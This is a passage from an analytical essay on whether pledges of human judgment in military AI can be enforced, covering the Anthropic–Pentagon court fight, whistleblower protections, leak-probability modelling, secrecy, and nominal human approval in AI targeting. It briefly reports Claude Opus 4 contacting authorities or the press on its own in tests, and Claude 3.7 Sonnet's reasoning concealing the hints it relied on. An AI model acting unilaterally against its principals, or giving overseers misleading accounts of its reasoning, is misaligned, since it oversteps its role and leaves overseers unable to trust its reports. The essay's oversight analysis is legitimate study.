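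Defense Secretary Hegseth objected that a company should not have a veto over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. These positions are consistent, since the Pentagon could want humans involved and still insist on making that decision itself. But no American statute bans autonomous weapons, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would have permitted the weapons Parnell said the Pentagon did not want.

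On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The Pentagon then designated the company a risk under two statutes, which is why two courts were hearing the dispute, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

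In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

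The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government users' requests more than once. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. (Lin had discussed an incident of this kind at a health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.)

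Katsas found no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation …* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under one statute, even though Lin found its use of the other statute illegal.

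The case is about whether the government may punish a supplier for its views or the conditions it sets, so neither court had to decide whether the military must keep humans in command. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon can buy another company's model and use it in autonomous weapons, since Judge Lin accepted that it may choose its own vendor. Anthropic would also have been a poor monitor of its own restrictions, because they were only contractual and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

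The litigation does suggest how judges might treat a challenge to AI command in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, wary of "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges who hesitate to interfere with a software purchase would be even less willing to order a fleet to wait for an officer's approval.

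However, Lin was willing to enforce procedure. A Pentagon regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. If Congress or the Pentagon made the review of autonomous weapons equally binding, a court might require the right official to carry it out, as long as someone had standing to sue.

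### Protecting people and releasing documents

Courts are more useful for protecting those who speak up. Even the judges who ruled against Anthropic agreed that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety. Their ruling gives less protection to a company that acts on its views by refusing a contract term. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

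Soldiers who refuse an order take a greater risk. In 1995, Michael New, an army specialist, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia that he considered illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and the military courts declined to rule on whether the deployment was legal, treating that as a political question. An officer who refused an order to switch off a human approval requirement would have a much better defence if a statute, rather than only a policy, prohibited the change.

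Judges can also order the government to release documents. After the killing of al-Aulaqi, *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the legal memo that justified it. An appeals court ordered its release in 2014, almost three years after the strike, because officials had already discussed much of its reasoning in public. A court could likewise order the release of a secret legal opinion that narrows what counts as a "major" operation, especially if officials had said publicly that their lawyers approved. It would be much less likely to order the release of the missile's software.

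A lawsuit can make documents public even when it isn't about a pledge. Anthropic's suit put three months of emails with the Pentagon into the court record, along with the four-page memo behind the designation. China's analysts can now read how hard the Pentagon fought a contractual ban on using Claude for autonomous warfare, nine months before Bessent announced that humans would always be involved.

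## Whether journalists and whistleblowers would expose a breach

A lawsuit over a secret breach would probably need a leak to get started, and so would most legislative inquiries. Democracies' advantage in exposing breaches therefore depends heavily on whether someone inside a military program talks and whether anyone acts on what they say.

### From knowing to punishing

Suppose a navy technician maintains a missile system that fires if an officer has not answered within five seconds. To expose the breach, she first has to notice the timer, which may be one line in a configuration file that she could easily mistake for a test setting. She also has to know what the government promised and conclude that the timer violates it, which is hard when the promise is only that humans will be "involved".

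Then she has to decide to speak. Speaking would risk her career and perhaps her liberty, and she may feel loyal to a crew whose lives the timer could save. Even if she speaks, her superiors may ignore her. Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the FBI's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic tests, as Grimes (2016) recounts in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. They took little notice until he went public.

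Even if a reporter listens to a whistleblower, an editor has to believe the story and agree to print it. *The New York Times* held back its story on warrantless wiretapping for about a year at the Bush administration's request and published it in December 2005.

After publication, the government can deny the story or refuse to discuss it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that leaks and even confessions often fail to get an allegation accepted as fact, because outsiders can rarely tell which ones to believe. A government may need only plausible deniability, and it may need secrecy only for a while, since exposure does not undo what a secret plan has already achieved.

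### What the law offers an insider

American law gives the technician two official channels, the Pentagon's inspector general and Congress. It bars commanders from punishing service members who use either one to report lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public.

A 1998 law gives intelligence staff a separate procedure. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. Congress learned of it only because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

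These channels work only if inspectors general are independent. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. That September, Defense Secretary Hegseth told senior officers there would be no more anonymous complaints.

A broken pledge may not count as wrongdoing. If the defense secretary signed a classified instruction to use the timer, it might violate no law or regulation, and the 1998 law does not cover differences of opinion about public policy. An official could tell the technician that she merely disagreed with the policy. But if a statute required an officer's consent, she would be reporting a violation of the law. Lying to Congress about a secret program also counts as an urgent concern, so an intelligence analyst would have better grounds for a complaint if an official denied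 the timer's existence at a hearing than for a complaint about the timer itself.

Courts do little to protect whistleblowers. Service members cannot sue their commanders over reprisals. They can ask a military board to correct their records, but judges defer heavily to its decisions. The main whistleblower law for civil servants excludes the intelligence agencies, whose staff have to appeal within the executive branch. Judges also normally will not second-guess a decision to revoke a security clearance (*Department of the Navy v. Egan*, 1988). An analyst needs a clearance to do her job, so her agency can end her career by revoking it, without admitting that it is punishing her. Employees of most defence contractors have more protection because they can take a reprisal claim to a federal court, but that law does not protect them if they give classified information to a newspaper.

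An insider who leaks classified evidence of a breach risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison for each count. The act has no public-interest defence, so a jury cannot acquit on the ground that the public needed to know. Reporters are much safer. The Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government has never convicted a journalist under the act simply for publishing secrets.

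Canada gives insiders a better chance. Its secrecy law lets people permanently bound to secrecy argue that the public interest in a disclosure outweighed the harm. They must normally have raised the matter with a senior official and then with an independent review body, unless they had to speak at once to prevent death or serious injury. The defence also requires that they were trying to reveal a crime, so a technician who disclosed a broken promise could not use it unless breaking the promise was also a crime.

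### What happened to three people who spoke

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, took his concerns about a wasteful surveillance program to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff, and later to a reporter. In 2010, prosecutors charged him with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the following year, and Drake received probation for a misdemeanour. By then his career in intelligence was over and he was working in an Apple Store.

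Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents on American drone warfare, which *The Intercept* published in October 2015. They showed that during five months of a campaign in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. Hale pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act and received 45 months in prison in 2021. Someone checking a pledge of human judgment would want this kind of evidence of how often the people choosing targets were wrong.

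Democracies can punish whistleblowers harshly. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and details of the country's secret nuclear weapons work in 1986. Before the paper published them, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and took him back to Israel. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel barred him from leaving the country. The government still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and many Israelis consider Vanunu a traitor.

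Vanunu's leak gave Israel's rivals excellent evidence but did its leaders almost no political harm at home. A leak like that can usefully warn a rival that a pledge is worthless, but it will not deter the next leader from breaking one.

Drake's prosecution was already well known when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, and it did not stop him. Some people will risk prison, but it is much harder to estimate how many others noticed wrongdoing, saw what had happened to Drake and kept quiet.

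### Reporters at the Pentagon

For decades, reporters worked inside the Pentagon and could walk its main corridors without an escort. The Pentagon began restricting their movements in May 2025. That October, it went further with rules that let it revoke a journalist's pass for "soliciting" information that officials had not approved for release, as Judge Paul Friedman explained in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). A public call for tips counted as soliciting. The rules covered classified information and some unclassified information.

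Journalists had to sign a form acknowledging the policy. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*. Reporters who refused handed in their passes. The Pentagon gave passes to new outlets, many friendly to the administration. One recipient, the commentator Tim Pool, said his company was "not an investigative news organization".

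*The New York Times* and its reporter Julian Barnes sued, and the case has gone back and forth since:

- On 20 March 2026, Friedman struck down the main provisions, finding them too vague and designed to weed out journalists the Pentagon disliked.
- On 23 March, the next working day, the Pentagon closed the reporters' offices and required an escort for every visit. It also replaced "solicitation" with "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure". One of Hegseth's advisers confirmed that the new wording meant the same thing.
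- On 9 April, Friedman blocked the new rules. He accused Hegseth of trying "to control the message", according to Courthouse News.
- On 27 April, an appeals court allowed the escorts for the time being, because Friedman's original order had not dealt with them.
- On 30 June, in a second lawsuit, Friedman blocked the escort rule as probable retaliation for the newspaper's reporting.
- On 16 July, the appeals court sided with the Pentagon again, by two votes to one, as CBS News reported in *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

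The July ruling is also temporary. It lets the Pentagon require escorts while the appeal continues, and the *Times* reported the court had agreed to speed up the case.

The escort rule would hardly have stopped Snowden, who contacted journalists by encrypted email and met them in Hong Kong. It matters more for the slow work of noticing and confirming changes. In his June opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Friedman described Barnes's testimony that reporting from the Pentagon often meant talking to a dozen or more people in a day. Now Barnes needs an appointment and an escort for each conversation, and rarely finds the trip worthwhile. Chris Meagher, a former Pentagon spokesman, testified that informal contact had helped reporters check their information.

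A reporter who hears about the five-second timer from one frightened technician would want to ask others about it, but few officials will discuss a classified missile while a minder listens. Hegseth's use of polygraph tests to find leakers, which the opinion also mentions, gives the technician another reason to stay silent.

Journalists have kept exposing things the Pentagon would rather hide. In March 2025, officials accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a Signal chat about imminent airstrikes in Yemen, and *The New York Times* later revealed a second chat that included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wife and brother. Neither story depended on unescorted access to the Pentagon. But both concerned messages on ordinary phones, and engineers are not supposed to discuss missile software that way, so similar leaks may be less likely to expose a breach of an AI commitment.

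### How exposure depends on the number of insiders

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a simple formula for how long a group can keep a secret. If N people know it and each has a chance p per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, the yearly rate of exposure is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p, the chance that an insider leaks in a given year, from three American scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, the FBI's forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. PRISM ran for about six years before Snowden exposed it. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about the program and that it had at least an even chance of being exposed within those six years. These assumptions give about 4 leaks per million insiders per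 year. The same method gives almost the same rate for Tuskegee, but about 245 per million for the FBI.

The formula gives these chances of exposure within ten years:

| People who know | At 4 leaks per million per year | At 245 leaks per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |

The earlier calculation of when a secret breach is worthwhile used an exposure rate of 2% a year for a tightly held program and 10% for a leaky one. At Grimes's low leak rate per insider, a program would need about 5,000 insiders to reach 2% and more than 25,000 to reach 10%. At the high rate, it would need about 80 and a little over 400. Most weapons programs therefore look fairly safe from leaks at the low rate, but at the high rate secrecy looks hopeless for any program with a thousand insiders.

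The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how many people knew each secret. Hagen objects that Grimes counted whole agencies, although most NSA employees probably could never have exposed PRISM. If only 300 people had known about it, the same method would give a rate of about 409 per million, a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers so that the estimates would favor the secret-keepers.

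Another of Hagen's objections works in the opposite direction. The rate is based on three secrets that all came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. If most such secrets are never exposed, the rate is too high. Grimes recognised the problem but thought that the generous headcounts more than made up for it. That is a guess, though it is difficult to do better with only three cases.

The formula also treats insiders from very different cases as interchangeable. Researchers published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so an outsider could have read about it in a library. Snowden had to copy secret files and flee the country.

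It also assumes that insiders act independently and that any leak is enough to expose the secret. In practice, insiders influence one another. A team that trains together may persuade its doubters to keep quiet, while one resignation may encourage others. Military programs also choose members for their discretion and tell each of them as little as possible, so the true leak rate for a small, carefully chosen group is probably lower than the average for a large agency.

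Still, most of these objections don't change the main lesson that a small group can keep a secret for years. Even at 409 leaks per million, a secret shared by 20 people would have only an 8% chance of coming out in ten years. Grimes thought that secrets last mainly because few people know them, not because those people are unusually good at keeping quiet.

The formula cannot show how much better democracies are at exposing secrets, because all three cases come from the United States, so the comparison with China has to rest on cruder evidence. China's press cannot publish military secrets, and its courts can sentence people to death for passing them to foreigners. Some Chinese insiders have still spoken out. In 2003, the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong revealed that Beijing was hiding SARS cases. Chinese broadcasters ignored his letter, but *Time* magazine published his account, and the government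 soon dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. However, Jiang could count patients in hospital wards, and the disease was already spreading abroad. A Chinese engineer who wanted to reveal a secret about missile software would have less evidence and be in much greater danger.

### When AI does the staff work

A secret military program once needed many people to plan it, write and test its software, draft the legal opinions and review the records. AI systems can now do much of that work. At Grimes's low rate, if a program needed 20 insiders instead of 1,000, the chance of exposure within ten years would fall from 4% to under 0.1%.

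A pledge to keep human judgment in military decisions is unusually hard to police. Most secret programs gain potential witnesses as they grow, because they need more people. With AI, the more decisions a military hands over, the fewer people are present when they are made. An officer who used to approve each missile launch would notice if the system stopped requiring her approval, but her successor might never learn that it had been required.

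Replacing staff does much less to protect a secret that many people already know. If 10,000 people helped to build a fleet that they knew would fight without human approval, they would still know it after AI took over their jobs. Grimes first calculated that the danger of exposure eventually falls as insiders die, but *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the formula, and under the corrected version the chance that a secret has come out only rises with time. Former staff cannot reveal a breach that begins after they leave. Engineers may remember how the missile system worked, but they would not know that somebody changed its timer last month.

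AI systems could conceivably report wrongdoing themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press when it found apparent fraud in tests that gave it email access and instructions to act boldly. A defence ministry would be unlikely to give such a system access to both secrets and the internet, and would have good reason to demand a model that does not report wrongdoing to outsiders.

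### Suppliers as insiders

Militaries depend on laboratories, contractors and cloud companies to help build most of their AI, and the employees of these organizations may learn what the software is for. Many of these employees never chose a military career, and they can often find another job more easily than an intelligence officer can.

Technology company employees can publicly challenge military AI work, as Google's did over Project Maven. In 2018, they learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. The news reached the press in March, thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

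Journalists can also expose breaches of a cloud supplier's rules, which the supplier can then punish. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, whose rules forbade mass surveillance of civilians, investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the following month. An army that kept its data on its own servers would have been harder to catch, and no supplier could have cut off its services.

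These additional insiders could offset part of the effect of automation. If AI cut the military staff who knew about a program from 1,000 to 20, but 500 people at its suppliers also knew, the chance of exposure within ten years would be about 2% at Grimes's low rate. That is about half the chance with the original 1,000 staff and more than twenty times the chance with the 20 alone.

But suppliers' employees can expose a breach only if they know about it, and knowing about the contract is not enough. The Pentagon had announced Project Maven in 2017, and the protesters objected to Google's involvement, not to a broken promise. On a classified network, an AI company may not know what its model is doing, as Anthropic found with Claude. The protest also failed to stop the project, because other companies took over the work. Maven grew into the system that the US military reportedly used in the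 Iran war.

AI companies can also dismiss employees who talk to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent group that tests AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

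The dispute was not about military work, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, it could discourage an engineer from reporting a military customer. Three researchers lost their jobs after a dispute over sensitive information, and calling a reporter would be much riskier than dealing with METR, which their company had allowed to examine its systems.

She has limited legal protection. In 2025, California passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of those risks. Since no American statute requires an officer to approve each missile launch, the five-second timer would probably count as lawful.

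### Sagar's dilemma

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that leaks have an awkward place in a democracy. Legislators and judges depend on the executive for information about its secrets, so officials who abuse secrecy can often hide the abuse from them. Unauthorised disclosure may then be the only effective check. But leakers are unelected, and they may have misunderstood what they saw or want to damage a rival. The public cannot easily judge, because the relevant evidence is still secret.

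Sagar therefore thought that a leak of classified information is justified only if it reveals real wrongdoing, rests on clear evidence, avoids disproportionate harm to national security and discloses no more than necessary. He thought leakers should also identify themselves, so that others can examine their motives.

A broken pledge to keep human judgment over the use of force would be hard to expose. If the pledge was never law, officials can argue that they changed a policy and did nothing wrong. Proof of the breach may consist of software that shows how fast a missile reacts, which would be useful to an enemy. A technician who speaks out under her own name could spend years in prison. The officers who described Israel's Lavender system to *+972* understandably stayed anonymous, but this made their accounts harder to check.

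A leaker's mistake could destroy a pledge that both sides are keeping. Suppose the technician finds the five-second timer in a test version of the software and believes the whole fleet uses it. If a newspaper prints her story, the navy may be unable to refute it without publishing classified code. China might conclude that the United States has broken its word and respond by letting its own missiles fire without approval.

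Prosecuting fewer leakers would therefore produce more true warnings and probably more false ones. A safer arrangement would let the technician take the code to an inspector or committee that could read it, test her claim and publish a conclusion without the secret details. They could tell a test setting from an operational one. But China would have to trust their word that the fleet was keeping the pledge, and a government that wanted to hide a breach would try to control who was appointed.

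## What secrecy and the opacity of AI keep from overseers

To settle the technician's complaint about the five-second timer, an inspector would need to get access to the program and understand what was in it. Secrecy rules keep most people out of such programs, including most members of Congress, and AI systems are hard to understand even with full access. An inspector who could read every file might still be unable to tell whether officers had thought about the strikes they approved.

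### Who gets to look

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much harm its release could do. To see a file, a reader needs both a clearance and an official reason. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former government lawyer, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who has access to nuclear secrets for one case but would learn nothing about a counterterrorism operation elsewhere.

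Special access programs have tighter limits, and the government does not acknowledge that some of them exist. Under *10 USC 119*, the Pentagon must report on these programs to the defense committees of Congress every year and notify them before it starts a new one. But the defense secretary can leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security, and then has to give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, at most a dozen people in a Congress of 535. A parallel law, which GovInfo reproduces, allows the same for programs under a different set of access controls.

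Presidents have not always accepted even these duties. In a 2017 spending law, Congress repeated the requirement for 30 days' notice of new programs. When Trump signed it, he wrote that he expected to give notice in most cases but might have to act faster in some, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

The Pentagon could easily justify a restricted briefing on a missile that fires without an officer's consent, since an enemy could learn from the details how fast it reacts. One senator's experience suggests that such a briefing might achieve little. In July 2003, officials told Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that day, quoted by Media Matters (2006), Rockefeller said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney"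 and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, "much less endorse" it. He released the letter in December 2005, after *The New York Times* exposed the wiretapping.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing and was scornful. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005), he said that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have held up legislation or nominations, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor. But Rockefeller could not have told his colleagues why he wanted their votes, and a senator who reveals secrets on the floor can expect to lose access to later ones.

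Restricted briefings also tend to become routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes the best-known kind, which Congress created in 1980 for "rare" and especially sensitive covert actions. In these cases, presidents may inform only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both chambers and of the two intelligence committees. In a 2006 speech reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Arlen Specter complained that presidents had told only these eight for decades and ignored their duty to inform the full committees. The wiretapping briefings went to an even smaller "Gang of Four", an arrangement with no basis in statute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

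A legislator who knows a secret can at least hint at it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public learned it two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Wyden's warning revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, argues that this makes a large difference. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that the government is withholding something, and deep if they do not suspect it. Pozen, a legal scholar, took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who pointed out that people can decide whether to look for a shallow secret. Vigilance does not help them find a deep one, because they have no reason to look for it.

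In practice, secrets fall along a range between the two. Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The sorts of people can matter more than the number. If only the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials know of a plot to kill a foreign prime minister, they probably share an outlook and habits of secrecy. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, might stop the plot. Similarly, telling three military lawyers about the five-second timer might do more to protect the pledge than telling thirty missile engineers.

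A published pledge with classified procedures is a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know something is being withheld. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09 and see that the Pentagon does not publish how it applies the directive to each weapon. A senator can then demand a briefing, a newspaper can sue for documents, and a rival can prepare for the worst. If a program secretly hands decisions to AI while the pledge stays in force, the secret is deep, because outsiders do not know that anything is being withheld. The pledge helps hide such a program, since a legislator who wonders whether missiles can fire without an officer's consent will find a public document that seems to rule this out, and may look no further.

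Pozen notes that hardly any secret is deep when described generally enough. Chinese officers know that the Pentagon wants faster weapons, so they may assume that something like the timer exists, even if most of Congress has never considered the possibility. This would be the worst combination for a pledge of human judgment, because the rival would already distrust the pledge and the people who could punish a breach would not know to look for one.

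Making deep secrets shallower would help, and Pozen thinks governments can often do this without revealing what the secrets contain. For example, the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons that have a classified exemption from human approval. If the number rose from zero to three, the armed services committees would know what to ask about. But Condon, another legal scholar, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. A legislator who knows that the rules for a strike are classified still does not know whether those rules are lawful.

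### A black box inside another

Deeks calls the combination of secrecy and AI a "double black box". The outer box is national security secrecy, and the inner box is the AI systems that agencies are adding. Even their designers cannot fully explain how these systems work, because a neural network spreads what it has learned across an enormous number of internal values, and no single value shows why it mistook, say, a truck for a missile launcher.

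Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes what secrecy and the opacity of AI hide from people whose job is to check the executive. According to a review by Patel (2025), *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, legislators may not learn why an AI weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether autonomy contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a contractor trained it. In a Just Security article also called *The Double Black Box*, Deeks expects serious errors by algorithms to make it harder for inspectors general to decide who was at fault.

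An overseer could ask the AI system to explain itself, but Deeks warns that it may make up a plausible explanation. Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model, often used the hints, but its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people also invent reasons for what they do, often without realising it. Deeks agreed, but replied that Congress can question a cabinet secretary repeatedly until it is clear whether the account is consistent.

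Secrecy and the opacity of AI could each be easier to overcome without the other. Outside researchers are good at finding flaws in AI systems because thousands of them can test the same model and compare results, but secrecy rules bar them from testing a military one. The rules do give access to a few senior legislators, who are rarely engineers. Rockefeller needed a technician to help him understand wiretapping, which is much simpler than a targeting model.

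The opacity of AI matters less for some breaches than for others. The five-second timer is an ordinary line of code that any programmer with access could read. An inspector does not need to know how a model recognises ships to find out whether the system can fire at one without permission. Opacity matters more when an officer must approve each shot, because an officer who cannot tell why the system chose a target may have little to base a judgment on.

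### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk military and intelligence AI, modelled on the law for covert action. The president would have to approve the riskiest uses personally, after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff, an expert oversight board, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. She argues that if committees regularly asked why a system had selected one target over another, officials would have a reason to buy systems whose selections could be explained. Congress could also cut off funding for a system until it became accurate enough.

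Allies might also help. Countries that fight alongside the United States can often see some of what it keeps from its own public, and Deeks thinks their caution could restrain Washington when Congress is too worried about China to do so. A British officer aboard an American destroyer, for example, might well notice that nobody was approving the launches. But Britain would probably raise this privately, which would not reassure China.

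Faiza Patel, who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, welcomed most of these ideas but doubted they would be enough. She thought technology companies were unlikely to act as a check because they were pressing the government to adopt AI. She also asked whether members of Congress and their staff would understand the information even if they got it.

Her most important objection is that the notification rules for covert action and for sending troops into combat assume a distinct event that a president can report, such as a raid. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously and produce thousands of recommendations, and Congress would have to decide which of them it wanted to hear about.

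It could instead require notice whenever the human role changes. Switching on the five-second timer or removing a second officer from the approval process would require notice, because each is a distinct change made on a specific date. But this requirement would miss a gradual loss of control. If the number of recommendations doubled while the number of officers stayed the same, officers would have half as long to consider each one, but there would be no rule change to report.

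Software can also hide choices about what a rule means. Deeks describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that enforced a speed limit. The groups received different instructions, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether to allow for the weather. A requirement for "human judgment" is much vaguer than a speed limit, so programmers who build it into a targeting system will make many more such choices, and legislators will see few of them.

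### Approval without judgment

A pledge of human judgment is hard to verify because it is partly a promise about how people will think. Two officers can press the same button after the same number of seconds when only one of them has weighed the evidence. The other has given only nominal approval if she lacked the time, information or freedom to refuse, and has been careless if she had all three, but the log looks the same either way.

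The reporting on Israel's Lavender system shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether human review is meaningful. Officers told *+972* that they spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which excerpts the story, one said that he mainly checked that the target was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had selected someone. *+972* also reported that the army knew that about one in ten selections was wrong, and that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts.

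If the officers are right, their approval was nominal because they had too little time and almost no information, even if they were free to say no. Checking that the target was a man would have caught the machine's mistakes only when it had selected a woman.

The Israeli military (IDF) denies most of this. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is not a list of people it may attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said that its procedures call for a separate assessment of likely civilian harm for every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

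Both accounts could be largely true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent check, and its officers can spend only 20 seconds on it. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this is evidence more about the tools than about the people reviewing their output. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but conceded that nobody could fully assess the reports without access to the military's systems. Israel has courts, elections and a lively press, part of which broke the story, but these institutions produced no public finding on whether the serious allegation or the denial was right.

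### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States had to defend its own use of AI in the war that began in February 2026, in which its forces relied on the Maven Smart System to find and organise targets in Iran. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had helped to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In a June court filing about xAI's Grok model, his office said the military had hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

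Officials have insisted just as firmly that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a video quoted by Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

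These statements do not conflict, but they leave out what an overseer would most want to know. Stanley's written statement gave no figure for how long an officer looked at each target. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Individual reviews may have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months beforehand. The pace still makes the number of reviewers and the length of their reviews important, and the Pentagon has been much readier to talk about its speed than about either of these.

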